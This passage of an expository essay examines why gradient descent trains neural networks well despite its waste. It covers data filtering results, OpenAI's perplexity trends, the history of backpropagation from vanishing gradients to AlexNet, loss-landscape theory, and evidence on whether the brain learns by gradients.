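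They compared this problem with two large families of problems that always have a solution. In the first family, you can solve a problem by making small improvements until none are left, such as shortening a route through several cities by swapping neighbouring stops. In the second, a theorem about fixed points guarantees a solution. The same theorem implies that if you stir a glass of water, at least one particle ends up where it started. The four researchers proved that the gradient descent problem is as hard as any problem that belongs to both families, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for all of those problems.

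Here "fast" means that extra precision takes little extra time. Gradient descent isn't fast in this sense, because doubling the precision can take four times as long. At that rate, each extra decimal place multiplies the time by 100, and six extra places multiply it by a trillion, which would be far too slow for some kinds of scientific computing.

The theorem matters much less for neural networks, because training doesn't require finding the best weights to ten decimal places, and the hardest possible landscapes needn't resemble the ones that arise in training. It is also poor evidence that gradient descent is wasteful, because if the difficulty lies in the problem, switching to another method won't remove it.

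### The same effort for every token

A language model trains by predicting the next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to measure the error. The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to "chocolate". Averaging this loss over all tokens gives the log-perplexity, and raising e to that power gives the perplexity.

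Training an ordinary dense network takes the same computation for every token, however little the model has left to learn from it. Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 99 percent in an easy case and 1 percent in a hard one. The loss is 0.01 for the easy token and 4.6 for the hard one. The model converts a score for each token into a probability, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the right token's score is its probability minus 1. That is −0.01 for the easy token and −0.99 for the hard one, so the signal at that score is 99 times weaker for the easy token. Both tokens still require the usual six operations per weight, because each contributes to the gradient for every weight.

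Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 reduce this waste by using only some of their weights for each token. But they still use the same amount of computation for every token, no matter how hard it is to predict.

Tokens that the model learns nothing from are hard to skip. The training program can identify them only after the forward pass, which has already used two of the six operations. Later tokens may also depend on them through attention, so the errors from those later tokens still have to pass back through them. If half the tokens were of this kind and the program could skip their backward pass completely, it would save a third of the arithmetic, but in practice it would save less.

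### Choosing the data

It is more practical to choose good text before training starts. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured how much this has helped. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a public training recipe, which includes the network design, the optimiser and settings such as the learning rate, and a public collection of text. They then trained models on combinations of the recipes and collections, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

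The 2019 text contained about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newer collections draw on much more of the internet and filter it more cleverly. For example, their builders may train a classifier to predict which text will improve a model.

Patel and Han found that, at the largest scale they tested (10¹⁹ operations), better data had made training 12 times as efficient since 2019, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. With the newer data, a model needed a twelfth of the computation to match one trained on the older data. The two gains were mostly independent. If they multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient overall, so the computation needed halved roughly every 13 months.

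These were small experiments. By the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per weight, 10¹⁹ operations would train a model with about 290 million weights. Apertus used more than 600,000 times as much computation. Patel and Han think filtering may matter less for large models. Bad text crowds out good text in a small model because its capacity is limited, but a large model has capacity to spare, so gradient descent may be able to learn the useful parts without filtering.

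Strict filtering can also leave too little text. If a filter keeps the best 5 percent of a trillion tokens, a training run of two trillion tokens has to go through them 40 times. Patel and Han cite evidence that dozens of passes over excellent text work worse than fewer passes over a larger collection of more average text.

The recipes may also have mattered more than the figure of 3.7 suggests, because a small-scale comparison can't measure whether they made very large training runs possible. Patel and Han argue that this was the recipes' main benefit, since extra computing power would have been no use without changes that kept the gradients stable and the memory needs manageable.

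### When data are scarce

Filtering saves computation by using fewer poor examples. Other researchers have used more computation to learn more from each example. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens. Making more passes over the data or using a bigger model eventually made the results worse, because the models fitted the training text too closely. The researchers prevented this by shrinking the weights about 30 times as strongly as usual, then trained several models and averaged their predictions. They estimated that with unlimited computation, this approach would need about a fifth as much data as their baseline.

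Q Labs' q0 project reported a larger gain by similar means, though against a different baseline. Both results suggest that a standard training run leaves much of the information in its examples unused. However, extracting that information took a lot of extra computation, so a lab with plenty of text and limited computing power may be right not to try.

### Are the largest models getting more efficient?

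Companies rarely publish enough to show how efficiently they train their best models, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released some relevant data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most of the progress in AI comes from training better predictors of text, and proposes perplexity as a shared measure of that progress.

OpenAI tested 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on code from its own software that it had kept out of their training data. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The loss, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. These rates correspond to falls in perplexity of about 2 percent and 14 percent a year. METR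 notes that standard scaling laws, which predict the loss from the amount of computation, would suggest a slowdown.

A sudden improvement like this could mean that OpenAI found a lot of waste to remove, that it used more computation, or both. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed, because the chart shows the loss by date, not by the amount of computation. Raschka says he would love to see a chart of the loss by computation.

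gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a fairly ordinary explanation. By this account, OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, two years of research improvements arrived at once, and the company could also move quickly to much larger training runs. The research improvements would be evidence of earlier waste, while the larger runs would not. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally and not for METR, said that gains in compute efficiency seem to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

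The measurements may have problems. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. If the tokens became longer, each would be harder to predict, and the losses wouldn't be comparable without a correction. It isn't clear whether OpenAI made one. The set of test code was also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact.

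Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the perplexity of the base models behind 19 open reasoning models on code, web pages and other text, and found that the three were strongly correlated. This partly addresses another worry, that newer models might be better at predicting code just because their training data contain more of it. Anthropic has since published a curve for its own models, in which the loss also falls over time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, presents it as a response to OpenAI's curve.

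The OpenAI data suggest waste, but the small experiments by Patel and Han are better evidence because they held the amount of computation fixed. If a newer recipe and newer data can do the same job with 1/44 of the computation, about 98 percent of the computation in the 2019 version was unnecessary.

The published improvements all kept gradient descent. The recipes that Patel and Han compared, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, changed the network's design, its starting weights and the size of each step, but they all used backpropagation to find the gradient. Muon starts from the same gradient as AdamW. So a large part of the waste came from how people used gradient descent, and they could remove that part without replacing the method. Nobody knows how much of the remaining waste comes from following the gradient at all, because no other method has trained a large language model well enough to compare.

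## Why does gradient descent work well despite the waste?

Backpropagation became widely known in 1986, but it didn't become the standard method in computer vision until after 2012. In that time the networks, the data and the computers changed, while the gradient calculation hardly did, so the delay offers clues about what gradient descent needs to work well.

When a journal reprinted *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* in 2017, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that backpropagation had worked for a variety of tasks in the 1980s but had disappointed its advocates. The networks with many layers, which should have given the best results, were the hardest to train. The three thought these networks had needed far more labelled data and computation. That probably explains most of the disappointment, but the networks also had a design problem.

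### Vanishing gradients

The logistic function's slope is never more than 0.25, so an error passing back through logistic units shrinks at every layer unless the weight is above 4. Sepp Hochreiter, who analysed vanishing gradients in his 1991 thesis, explained that large weights don't solve the problem because they push units onto the flat parts of the logistic curve, where the slope is close to zero.

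Take a long chain of logistic units with no biases and the same weight on every connection. After the first few units, the activity settles at a fixed level, and each further unit multiplies the error by the same factor, the weight times the slope:

| Weight | Activity | Slope | Factor per layer | Error left after ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.225 | 0.22 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1.7 | 0.79 | 0.164 | 0.28 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
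| 4 | 0.98 | 0.019 | 0.08 | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ |

Even the best weight, about 1.7, leaves only three millionths of the error. Raising the learning rate doesn't help, because it enlarges the steps in the last layers just as much.

Hochreiter's *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* studied recurrent networks, where each time step acts like another layer. In one test, a network read a sequence of symbols and had to remember the first to predict the last. A standard gradient method succeeded in up to 78 percent of attempts when the gap was four steps, but never when it was ten, even after five million training sequences.

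A network called long short-term memory (LSTM) succeeded every time with a gap of 100, after about 5,000 sequences. It has units that keep a value from one step to the next, so the error can pass back through them without shrinking. LSTM also learns by gradient descent, so the earlier failures came from the design of the networks.

### Hand-made features

Computer vision researchers could avoid deep networks by writing programs to extract features they expected to be useful, such as the directions of edges in small patches of an image, and training only a simple classifier on those features. A common choice was the linear support vector machine (SVM), which is trained to separate two classes with a flat boundary and as wide a margin as possible. Its loss is bowl-shaped, so it has no bad local minima, and it has no hidden layers in which the error signal could shrink to nothing. The hand-made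 features also reduced the need for labelled images, at a time when most collections had only tens of thousands.

This approach did well in the ImageNet competition, which began in 2010. Each program made five guesses about the object in a photograph, and an error meant that all five were wrong. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the winners in 2010 and 2011 both used hand-made features and SVMs, and had error rates of 28.2 and 25.8 percent.

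Some researchers also preferred hand-made features on principle. Krizhevsky and his co-authors recall that, around the time of their own success, a leading vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and others on the grounds that it used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

### Training one layer at a time

Interest in deep networks revived in 2006, when *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, by Hinton, Osindero and Teh, showed how to train them one layer at a time by stacking restricted Boltzmann machines. After this pretraining, backpropagation didn't have to train the early layers from scratch with a tiny error signal.

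Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues, in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, investigated why this pretraining helped. In one task, the network had to predict the next month's return on cotton futures from averages of past returns:

| Starting weights | Error on training data | Error on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.2% | 43.0% |
| Pretrained on the inputs alone | 35.7% | 35.8% |
| Pretrained with some use of the targets | 27.5% | 31.4% |

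Pretraining reduced the error even on the training data, so gradient descent from random initial weights had failed to find better weights that existed. This was the randomly initialised network's main problem, rather than overfitting, which means learning accidental details of the training examples.

Pretraining made almost no difference on a second task, which used measurements of abalone, and it failed on the cotton data when the first layer treated the inputs as probabilities instead of ordinary numbers. The further gain from using the targets fits Baldi and Sadowski's argument that the inputs alone don't generally determine the best hidden weights.

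### Why pretraining became unnecessary

Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, studied what went wrong in deep networks trained without pretraining. In a network with four hidden layers of logistic units, the activities in the last hidden layer quickly fell to nearly zero and stayed there for a long time. With five hidden layers, they never recovered.

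Glorot and Bengio suggest that the random early layers initially produce nothing useful, so training reduces their effect on the output by pushing the last hidden layer's activities toward zero. A logistic unit's curve is flat where its output is near zero, so almost no error gets back to improve the early layers. The tanh curve is steepest where its output is zero, so tanh units don't have this problem.

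The size of the starting weights also mattered. When an error passes back through a layer of n units, its variance changes by a factor of about n times the variance of the weights, if the slopes are close to 1. The usual starting weights made this factor 1/3. Over five layers, the variance would fall by a factor of 243, and the typical error by a factor of about 16. To keep signals at a steady size in both directions, Glorot and Bengio proposed

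variance of the weights = 2/(number of inputs + number of outputs)

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this means drawing weights between −0.055 and 0.055 instead of between −0.032 and 0.032. Such a small change made a surprisingly large difference on one of the tasks, which was to identify simple shapes in computer-generated images:

| Test error, five hidden layers | Shapes | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
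|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic units, usual weights | 82.6% | 2.2% | 57.3% |
| Tanh units, usual weights | 27.2% | 1.8% | 55.9% |
| Tanh units, new weights | 15.6% | 1.6% | 52.9% |

The gains on real images were much smaller, so better starting weights alone would not have beaten hand-made features.

Rectified units (ReLUs) removed another obstacle. Their slope is 1 whenever they are active, so the activation function doesn't shrink the error. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot et al.) found that networks of these units could reach their best performance without pretraining if they had plenty of labelled data.

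Residual connections made much deeper networks practical from 2015. If ten blocks in a row each multiply the error by 0.1, only a ten-billionth of it reaches the start. If each block also adds its input to its output, the factor becomes 1 + 0.1, and the error arrives at 2.6 times its original size.

### AlexNet

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered the 2012 ImageNet competition with a convolutional network now known as AlexNet. It had 60 million weights in eight layers and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. In their slides, they describe its training as "entirely supervised", starting from random weights (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012). Training took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games, each with 3 GB of memory.

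In the 2012 ImageNet competition, AlexNet had an error of 16.4 percent using only the supplied training images, almost ten points lower than the runner-up's 26.2 percent. The winning error is often given as 15.3 percent, but that entry used extra training images (ImageNet, 2012). The best three rival teams, which used hand-designed features, had error rates within a point of one another and did no better than the previous year's winner.

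In 2013, the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error rates as 6.7 percent in 2014, 3.57 percent in 2015 and 2.25 percent in 2017. A trained person gets about 5 percent wrong.

AlexNet's victory was evidence for learned features over hand-made ones, but it didn't test gradient descent against other learning rules. One of the losing teams, from Oxford, trained its SVMs with a form of stochastic gradient descent, whereas AlexNet used the gradient to train every layer.

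Several things had changed at once, so it's hard to say how much each contributed. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that a smaller network with ReLUs reached a given training error six times as fast as one with tanh units. They wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older units. Depth was also useful once people could train it, since removing any one of their network's five convolutional layers made the results worse, although each held at most 1 percent of the weights.

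### Are bad local minima rare?

Minsky and Hinton had both expected gradient descent to get stuck in local minima. A network's loss has an enormous number of minima, but many are equally good, because swapping two hidden units along with all their weights leaves the output unchanged. A layer of 16 hidden units therefore gives about 2 × 10¹³ arrangements of the same solution.

The gradient is also zero at saddle points, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. For example, a chain of two linear units with weights w₁ and w₂ and an input and target of 1 has the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Both derivatives are zero when both weights are zero, but raising both weights to 0.1 lowers the loss from 0.5 to about 0.49. Saddle points can slow gradient descent, but they rarely trap it.

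A point is a local minimum only if no direction leads downhill, and a larger network has more directions. This is a plausible reason to expect fewer local minima in large networks, but not a proof, because the directions aren't independent of one another.

*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) tested the idea in a case simple enough to analyse exactly. A teacher network with 17 hidden ReLUs generated the targets, and a student network had to learn to match them. The student also had 17 hidden units, so it could have copied the teacher perfectly, but it usually got stuck. Some of its units pointed in the opposite direction to the teacher's, and the others had adjusted to compensate, so turning any of the reversed units around would at first have increased the loss.

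Adding spare units made a large difference over 10,000 random starts:

| Hidden units in the student | Runs that matched the teacher |
|---|---|
| 17 | 13.1% |
| 18 | 59.3% |
| 19 | 99.6% |

Another comparison in the same paper gives 77.5 percent for 19 units, so the last figure may be too high, but the success rate still rose with each extra unit. One extra unit eliminated the traps with a single reversed unit by opening a way out, though some traps with several reversed units remained.

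There are also theorems about much wider networks. A network is overparameterised if it has more weights than it needs to fit its training data. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) summarises proofs that, under certain assumptions, every local minimum of such a network is as good as the best one. Other proofs show that gradient descent can reach zero training loss in these networks.

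But mathematicians have also proved that bad minima exist. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) cites both "Deep learning without poor local minima" and "Suboptimal local minima exist for wide neural networks with smooth activations". Such results can all be true because they depend on different assumptions about the network and the data. Huang and colleagues add that the theorems about infinitely wide networks give little indication of how wide a real one must be.

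The evidence on whether training runs into the bad minima in practice comes from experiments. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) describes work that found paths from the starting weights to good solutions that avoid local traps, and paths of low loss between separately trained solutions. No theorem guarantees this for a large language model. But such a model doesn't need the best possible weights to be useful, so gradient descent only has to avoid getting stuck at a high loss.

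### Why does it find solutions that generalise?

An overparameterised network can fit its training data in many ways, and some of them would work badly on new examples. Gradient descent tends to find some solutions more readily than others, even when their training loss is the same. This tendency is called implicit bias.

Suppose a linear unit with two inputs is trained on a single example, with inputs of 1 and 2 and a target of 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit perfectly. Every gradient step changes the weights in proportion to the inputs, so if both weights start at zero, w₂ is always twice w₁. Training therefore ends at weights of 1 and 2, whose squares add up to 5. Weights of 5 and 0 would also fit, but their squares add up to 25. For linear models with squared error, gradient descent from zero provably finds the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Small weights often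 help because they make the output less sensitive to irrelevant changes in the input.

For deep networks, the evidence is mostly experimental. *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2025) attributes their success on new data partly to a preference for simpler solutions. It also describes double descent, in which the error on new examples rises as a network becomes just large enough to fit its training data, then falls as the network grows further. Double descent is well documented, but the explanation based on simplicity is less certain because "simpler" is hard to define for a deep network.

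Noise in the gradient may also help. Stochastic gradient descent with a few examples per step tends to end up in flatter minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. The loss on new data is usually a slightly shifted version of the training loss. If the minimum shifts by 0.1 in some direction, the loss rises by 0.5 if the curvature in that direction is 100, but by only 0.005 if it is 1.

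However, flatness can't be the whole explanation. In the chain of two linear units, weights of 1 and 1 compute the same function as weights of 0.1 and 10, so they do equally well on new data. But the curvature with respect to the first weight is 1 for the first pair and 100 for the second. Measurements show that flat minima correlate with good performance, but it is still a conjecture that noise causes the good performance by steering training toward flat minima.

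Implicit bias wasn't enough for AlexNet, which "overfits a lot" according to its creators' slides. To reduce overfitting, they trained it on shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs and used dropout, which randomly switches off half the units in some layers at each step. Large language models depend less on implicit bias if they are trained on most of their text only once. Each batch is then new to the model, so lowering the expected loss on the next batch is almost the same as getting better at predicting new text.

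### One recipe for many networks

Gradient descent is also easy to reuse, because a new kind of layer or objective doesn't need a new learning rule. If every operation has a usable derivative, software can compute the gradient automatically.

The cheap gradient principle shows that gradients can be computed efficiently, but the evidence that networks learn from them comes from the networks people have trained. Between 2012 and 2017, the winning error on ImageNet fell from 16.4 to 2.25 percent through new network designs trained with backpropagation. The objective is as easy to change as the design. Glorot and Bengio found that a loss based on the probability of the right answer worked much better than squared error for classification, and switching to it only required changing the error at the output.

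Gradient descent probably succeeded largely because thousands of researchers could try different networks without having to solve the learning problem again, and everyone could use the improvements others found.

### Cheap matrix multiplication

Both passes of backpropagation consist mostly of matrix multiplications. GPUs are very good at this because they can do many simple calculations at once.

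According to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores in 2012 to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

This advantage is well measured, but it explains the success of neural networks better than the success of backpropagation. A Hebbian update for a batch of examples also multiplies one layer's matrix of activities by another's, and feedback alignment and forward-forward use matrix multiplication for their updates too. These methods also run well on GPUs, but they give worse results on hard tasks.

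### Did backpropagation win a lottery?

Hooker says that an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. She argues that this has happened repeatedly in computing. For example, symbolic AI benefited from programming languages suited to logic, such as LISP, while people who wanted to build neural networks had no convenient language until the 1990s.

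The same thing could now protect backpropagation from competitors. A new chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so manufacturers concentrate on calculations they know customers will want. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, which were meant to cope better with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar worry that chips optimised for transformers could discourage work on other designs for language models.

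One objection to the hardware explanation is that backpropagation had already beaten its rivals on the ordinary computers of the 1980s, when Sejnowski found it about ten times as fast as the Boltzmann machine. Hooker's own history supports this objection, since she argues that unsuitable hardware held deep networks back for decades. Hardware therefore hindered backpropagation before it helped. GPUs were originally made for graphics, and companies only later designed chips specifically for neural networks. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence what hardware companies build, so successful methods also attract suitable hardware.

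The reply is limited because the early comparisons involved small problems and few competitors. The objection is also stronger for network designs, since researchers adopted better starting weights, ReLUs and residual connections largely because these helped gradient descent.

Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Hardware probably strongly influenced when deep networks overtook hand-made features. It explains less well why people trained those networks with backpropagation, since most rival rules could run on the same machines. Hooker's concern applies more strongly to approaches that don't rely on matrix multiplication, because they have never had comparable investment in chips, software and network designs.

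## Does the brain learn more efficiently, and does it use gradients?

Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words a large language model needs, so the brain is the best evidence that much more efficient learning is possible. It is less clear whether this efficiency comes from a different learning rule. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain's rule resembles backpropagation.

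### Words and tokens

A child has typically heard fewer than 100 million words by age 13. The language model Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many.

BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, limits language models to 100 million words for this reason. On grammar tests, some of the first year's winners beat models trained on trillions of words, so a model can apparently learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears. In 2024 the organisers found that entries that used more computation tended to do better. They have since limited entrants to ten passes through the text, which still allows a billion words of training, counting repeats.

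One reply is that the brain inherits much of what it needs from evolution, whereas Apertus started from random weights. But the human genome, with about three billion letters, holds less than a gigabyte, which is too little to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses individually. Evolution could still have supplied a good wiring plan, useful objectives and an efficient learning rule. Nobody knows how much of the gap this explains.

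Children also learn from much more than text. Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has received about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, which is similar to the amount of text used to train the largest language models. Much of this visual data is repetitive, since one moment usually looks like the next, and blind children learn to talk without it. Children can also ask questions and test their guesses, which a model can't do when it learns from a fixed collection of text.

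The model also learns more than a child does. Apertus's training text covered over a thousand languages and far more facts than anyone could remember. A fair comparison would measure how much text a model needs to learn only what a 13-year-old knows, and BabyLM comes closest to testing that.

### Twenty watts

The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in 20 years. Training Apertus took about 5 gigawatt-hours, roughly what 1,400 brains use in that time.

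Per word, however, the brain uses more energy than the model. A brain uses about 2,300 kilowatt-hours in 13 years, which is over 80 joules for each of 100 million words, while Apertus used about 1.6 joules per word. The comparison is crude because the brain was also seeing, moving and keeping the body alive, but it suggests that training takes so much energy mainly because the model needs so many words.

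A trained model can also be copied, while every child has to learn from the beginning. According to Analytics India Magazine's *AI Likely to Outsmart Us Before We Decode the Brain*, Hinton said in a 2024 lecture that being able to copy and share knowledge makes digital models more efficient than brains, though they need much more power. If more than 1,400 people use a model instead of learning the same things themselves, training it takes less energy per person than training a brain, though running the model takes energy too.

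### Many connections or many examples

Hinton has also argued that backpropagation may be better than the brain at storing a lot of knowledge in few connections. In 2023 he pointed out that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections, around a hundredth as many as a brain, yet stored far more knowledge than any person.

The chatbots had also read far more, so this doesn't show that backpropagation is the better learning rule. Apertus was trained on over 200 tokens per weight, while a 13-year-old has heard about one word for every million synapses. Most of the brain's connections do things other than store facts, and a synapse may not hold the same amount of information as a weight.

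Some of the brain's advantage could therefore come from its size. Training several heavily regularised models with backpropagation also cut the data needed about fivefold, but that reduction is far smaller than the 100,000-fold gap.

In an interview with Nickl (2026), *How AI Can Learn Better*, the neuroscientist Benjamin Grewe blamed the learning method. He objected that conventional training adjusts every parameter for each task, while the brain uses only a small part of its resources for most tasks. Mixture-of-experts models already work somewhat like the brain in this respect and are trained with backpropagation, so his objection seems to support specialised networks more than it counts against gradients. Grewe's group is trying to build networks with separate modules for separate concepts, but has so far tested them only on fairly simple problems.

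### Why backpropagation seemed impossible in a brain

In 1989 Francis Crick argued in *Nature* that the brain was unlikely to use backpropagation. Taken literally, the algorithm would need information to travel rapidly backward along axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output. O'Reilly (2026) writes in *This is how the Neocortex Learns* that many scientists have since believed that backpropagation is fundamentally incompatible with biology.

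There are several separate objections:

- **Weight transport.** Synapses carry signals in one direction, so errors would have to return through other connections, and a synapse has no obvious way to match its strength to that of another synapse somewhere else.
- **Signed errors.** An error can be positive or negative, but a neuron can't fire fewer than zero times a second.
- **Separate phases.** Backpropagation finishes the forward pass before it sends errors back. A brain receives new input all the time and can't easily stop to learn from the last image.

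Huh (2026), in *The Self-Assembling Brain*, adds that the backward pathway would need to know the slope of every neuron's response.

### Errors as differences in activity

Timothy Lillicrap, Hinton and their co-authors replied in 2020 that the brain need not send errors as a separate kind of signal. Feedback connections could change the activity of hidden neurons, and the size and direction of the change could represent the error. For example, if a neuron fires 20 times a second before feedback arrives and 17 times a second afterwards, the change is −3, even though the firing rate is never negative. The Boltzmann machine and equilibrium propagation also learn from differences between two states.

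O'Reilly proposes a detailed way for the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, to do this. The proposal centres on the pulvinar, which is part of a relay deep in the brain called the thalamus. Many weak connections from higher areas of the cortex first produce a prediction in the pulvinar. A few very strong connections from lower areas then fire in a burst and replace the prediction with what actually happened. The pulvinar sends both patterns back to the cortex, one after the other, in a cycle of about a fifth of a second.

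A synapse could detect the difference by comparing a fast average of recent activity with a slow one. Suppose the fast average adjusts over about 20 milliseconds and the slow one over about 100. If activity rises from 25 to 50 spikes a second, then 100 milliseconds later the fast average is almost 50 and the slow one is about 41. The difference is positive, so the synapse should strengthen. If activity falls from 50 to 25, the difference is negative, and if activity stays the same, it is zero. O'Reilly suggests that two competing enzymes keep these averages, which requires one to respond faster than the other.

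O'Reilly also describes an experiment by Jang and others (2026) that tested the prediction on real neurons in a laboratory preparation. They made pairs of connected neurons fire at one rate for 100 milliseconds and then at the same or another rate for 100 more, and repeated this ten times:

| First rate | Second rate | Effect on the synapse |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per second | 50 per second | Stronger |
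| 50 per second | 25 per second | Weaker |
| 25 per second | 25 per second | No net change |
| 50 per second | 50 per second | No net change |

A simple Hebbian rule would predict the greatest strengthening in the last row, where both neurons were most active. The first two rows also have the same total activity but opposite results. These results are good evidence that synapses can respond to changes in activity as the theory requires. But the experimenters controlled the firing of both neurons, so the results don't show that feedback in a living brain produces the right changes.

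O'Reilly concludes that only this theory explains neocortical learning, a claim he calls "deliberately provocative". He argues partly that the brain must approximate backpropagation because no other method has been shown to scale toward human-level intelligence. That is a reason to look for gradients in the brain, but evolution could have found methods other than those that have worked on computers.

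### Making the backward connections match

Learning from differences in activity doesn't remove the weight transport problem. Feedback still changes a hidden neuron's activity in the wrong direction if the backward connections don't roughly match the forward ones. Fixed random backward connections can work, but they did badly on ImageNet, so a brain that learned this way would probably need to adjust them.

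Forward and backward weights can come to match, without either connection needing information about the other's strength, if both receive the same changes and both decay. Suppose a forward weight is 2, the corresponding backward weight is −1, and each shrinks by 1 percent per example. Adding the same amount to both doesn't affect the difference between them, so the difference shrinks by 1 percent each time. After 500 examples it has fallen from 3 to about 0.02.

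Researchers at Bern, Heidelberg and Okinawa found a way to use noise to match the connections that two neurons have to each other. University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026) explains that if these connections are unequal, one neuron will make the other fire more often than the reverse. Small random variations in spike timing reveal this imbalance, and each synapse can use the spikes it receives to correct it. In simulations, the method matched the connections and did much better on images than models that couldn't correct the imbalance, but backpropagation was still more accurate. The researchers say they want to understand learning with local information and build better brain-like chips, not replace backpropagation on ordinary computers.

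These methods still assume that someone has arranged the forward and backward pathways in advance. "The brain doesn't have an external designer or architect", Qianli Liao of MIT told Michalowski for *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery* (2026). Liao and his co-authors wanted to know how much of the learning circuit could form by itself.

*How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning* (Liao, Ziyin and colleagues, 2024; final version published October 2026) describes a network with one stream of units that carries the input forward and another that carries errors back. Connections between the streams guide learning but don't make units fire. All of these connections start out random and change according to local rules, and the streams can have different numbers of units.

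Liao and colleagues proved that the connections between the streams come to match one another if they learn at equal rates. The proof uses the same argument as the example of two decaying weights. They also proved that the network approximately follows a form of gradient descent if its backward pathway closely matches its forward one, but they did not prove that these two pathways will match. The mismatch usually shrank in successful runs, but it rose sharply in a failed run with four hidden layers.

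The experiments do show that the whole circuit is useful. When only the forward weights learned, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 40 percent, no better than a linear model's. When all the connections could learn, the circuit did about as well as backpropagation, although both reached only about 50 percent in these small networks. The best results came when the backward stream had five to eight times as many connections as the forward one. Feedback connections also outnumber forward ones in parts of the brain, but that is only weak support for the model because it could have many other explanations.

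Huh thinks depth will be a serious problem, since small errors in the backward pathway add up from layer to layer. The backward stream also doesn't depend on whether each forward unit is active, which did little harm on simple images but could matter more on harder tasks. The problem of separate phases remains too, because the network alternates between processing an image and learning from it.

### Looking for errors in living brains

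These models show only what a brain could do. Measuring errors in an animal is difficult because researchers usually don't know how a given neuron affects behaviour, so they can't tell what its error should be.

Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, avoided this problem by choosing how the neurons' activity would affect the task. They picked two groups of four or five neurons in a mouse's cortex and made a striped pattern on a screen rotate according to the difference in activity between the groups. The mouse received a reward when the pattern reached a target angle, so one group had to be more active than the other.

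All six mice learned the task. The researchers then looked for teaching signals in the dendrites, the branches through which neurons receive input. They measured activity far out on the main dendrite and close to the cell body, and calculated whether the outer signal was larger or smaller than expected from the activity near the cell body.

When the mouse was getting closer to the target, the outer signal was relatively large in the group that helped and relatively small in the group that hindered. When the mouse was getting further away, the pattern reversed. This happened in all six mice. If the brain sent one signal to every neuron, the two groups should have responded in the same way. In another set of mice, the researchers activated inhibitory cells that suppress the outer dendrites, which eliminated the opposite signals and disrupted learning.

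The study appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. Mark Harnett, who led the research, told MIT that it provided the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex. He said that learning from a chemical such as dopamine is inefficient because every neuron gets essentially the same signal.

This is the strongest evidence so far that the brain delivers something like the separate errors that backpropagation computes, but it is far from showing that the brain uses backpropagation. The signals depended on whether the error was rising or falling, whereas backpropagation's signals depend on the error itself. The experiment compared only two groups of neurons, so it tested the sign of the signal but not whether its size matched a gradient. The chosen neurons also controlled the screen directly, which makes them more like output units than hidden ones. But neighbouring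 neurons whose activity was correlated with one of the groups showed the same pattern, so such signals may also reach neurons without direct control.

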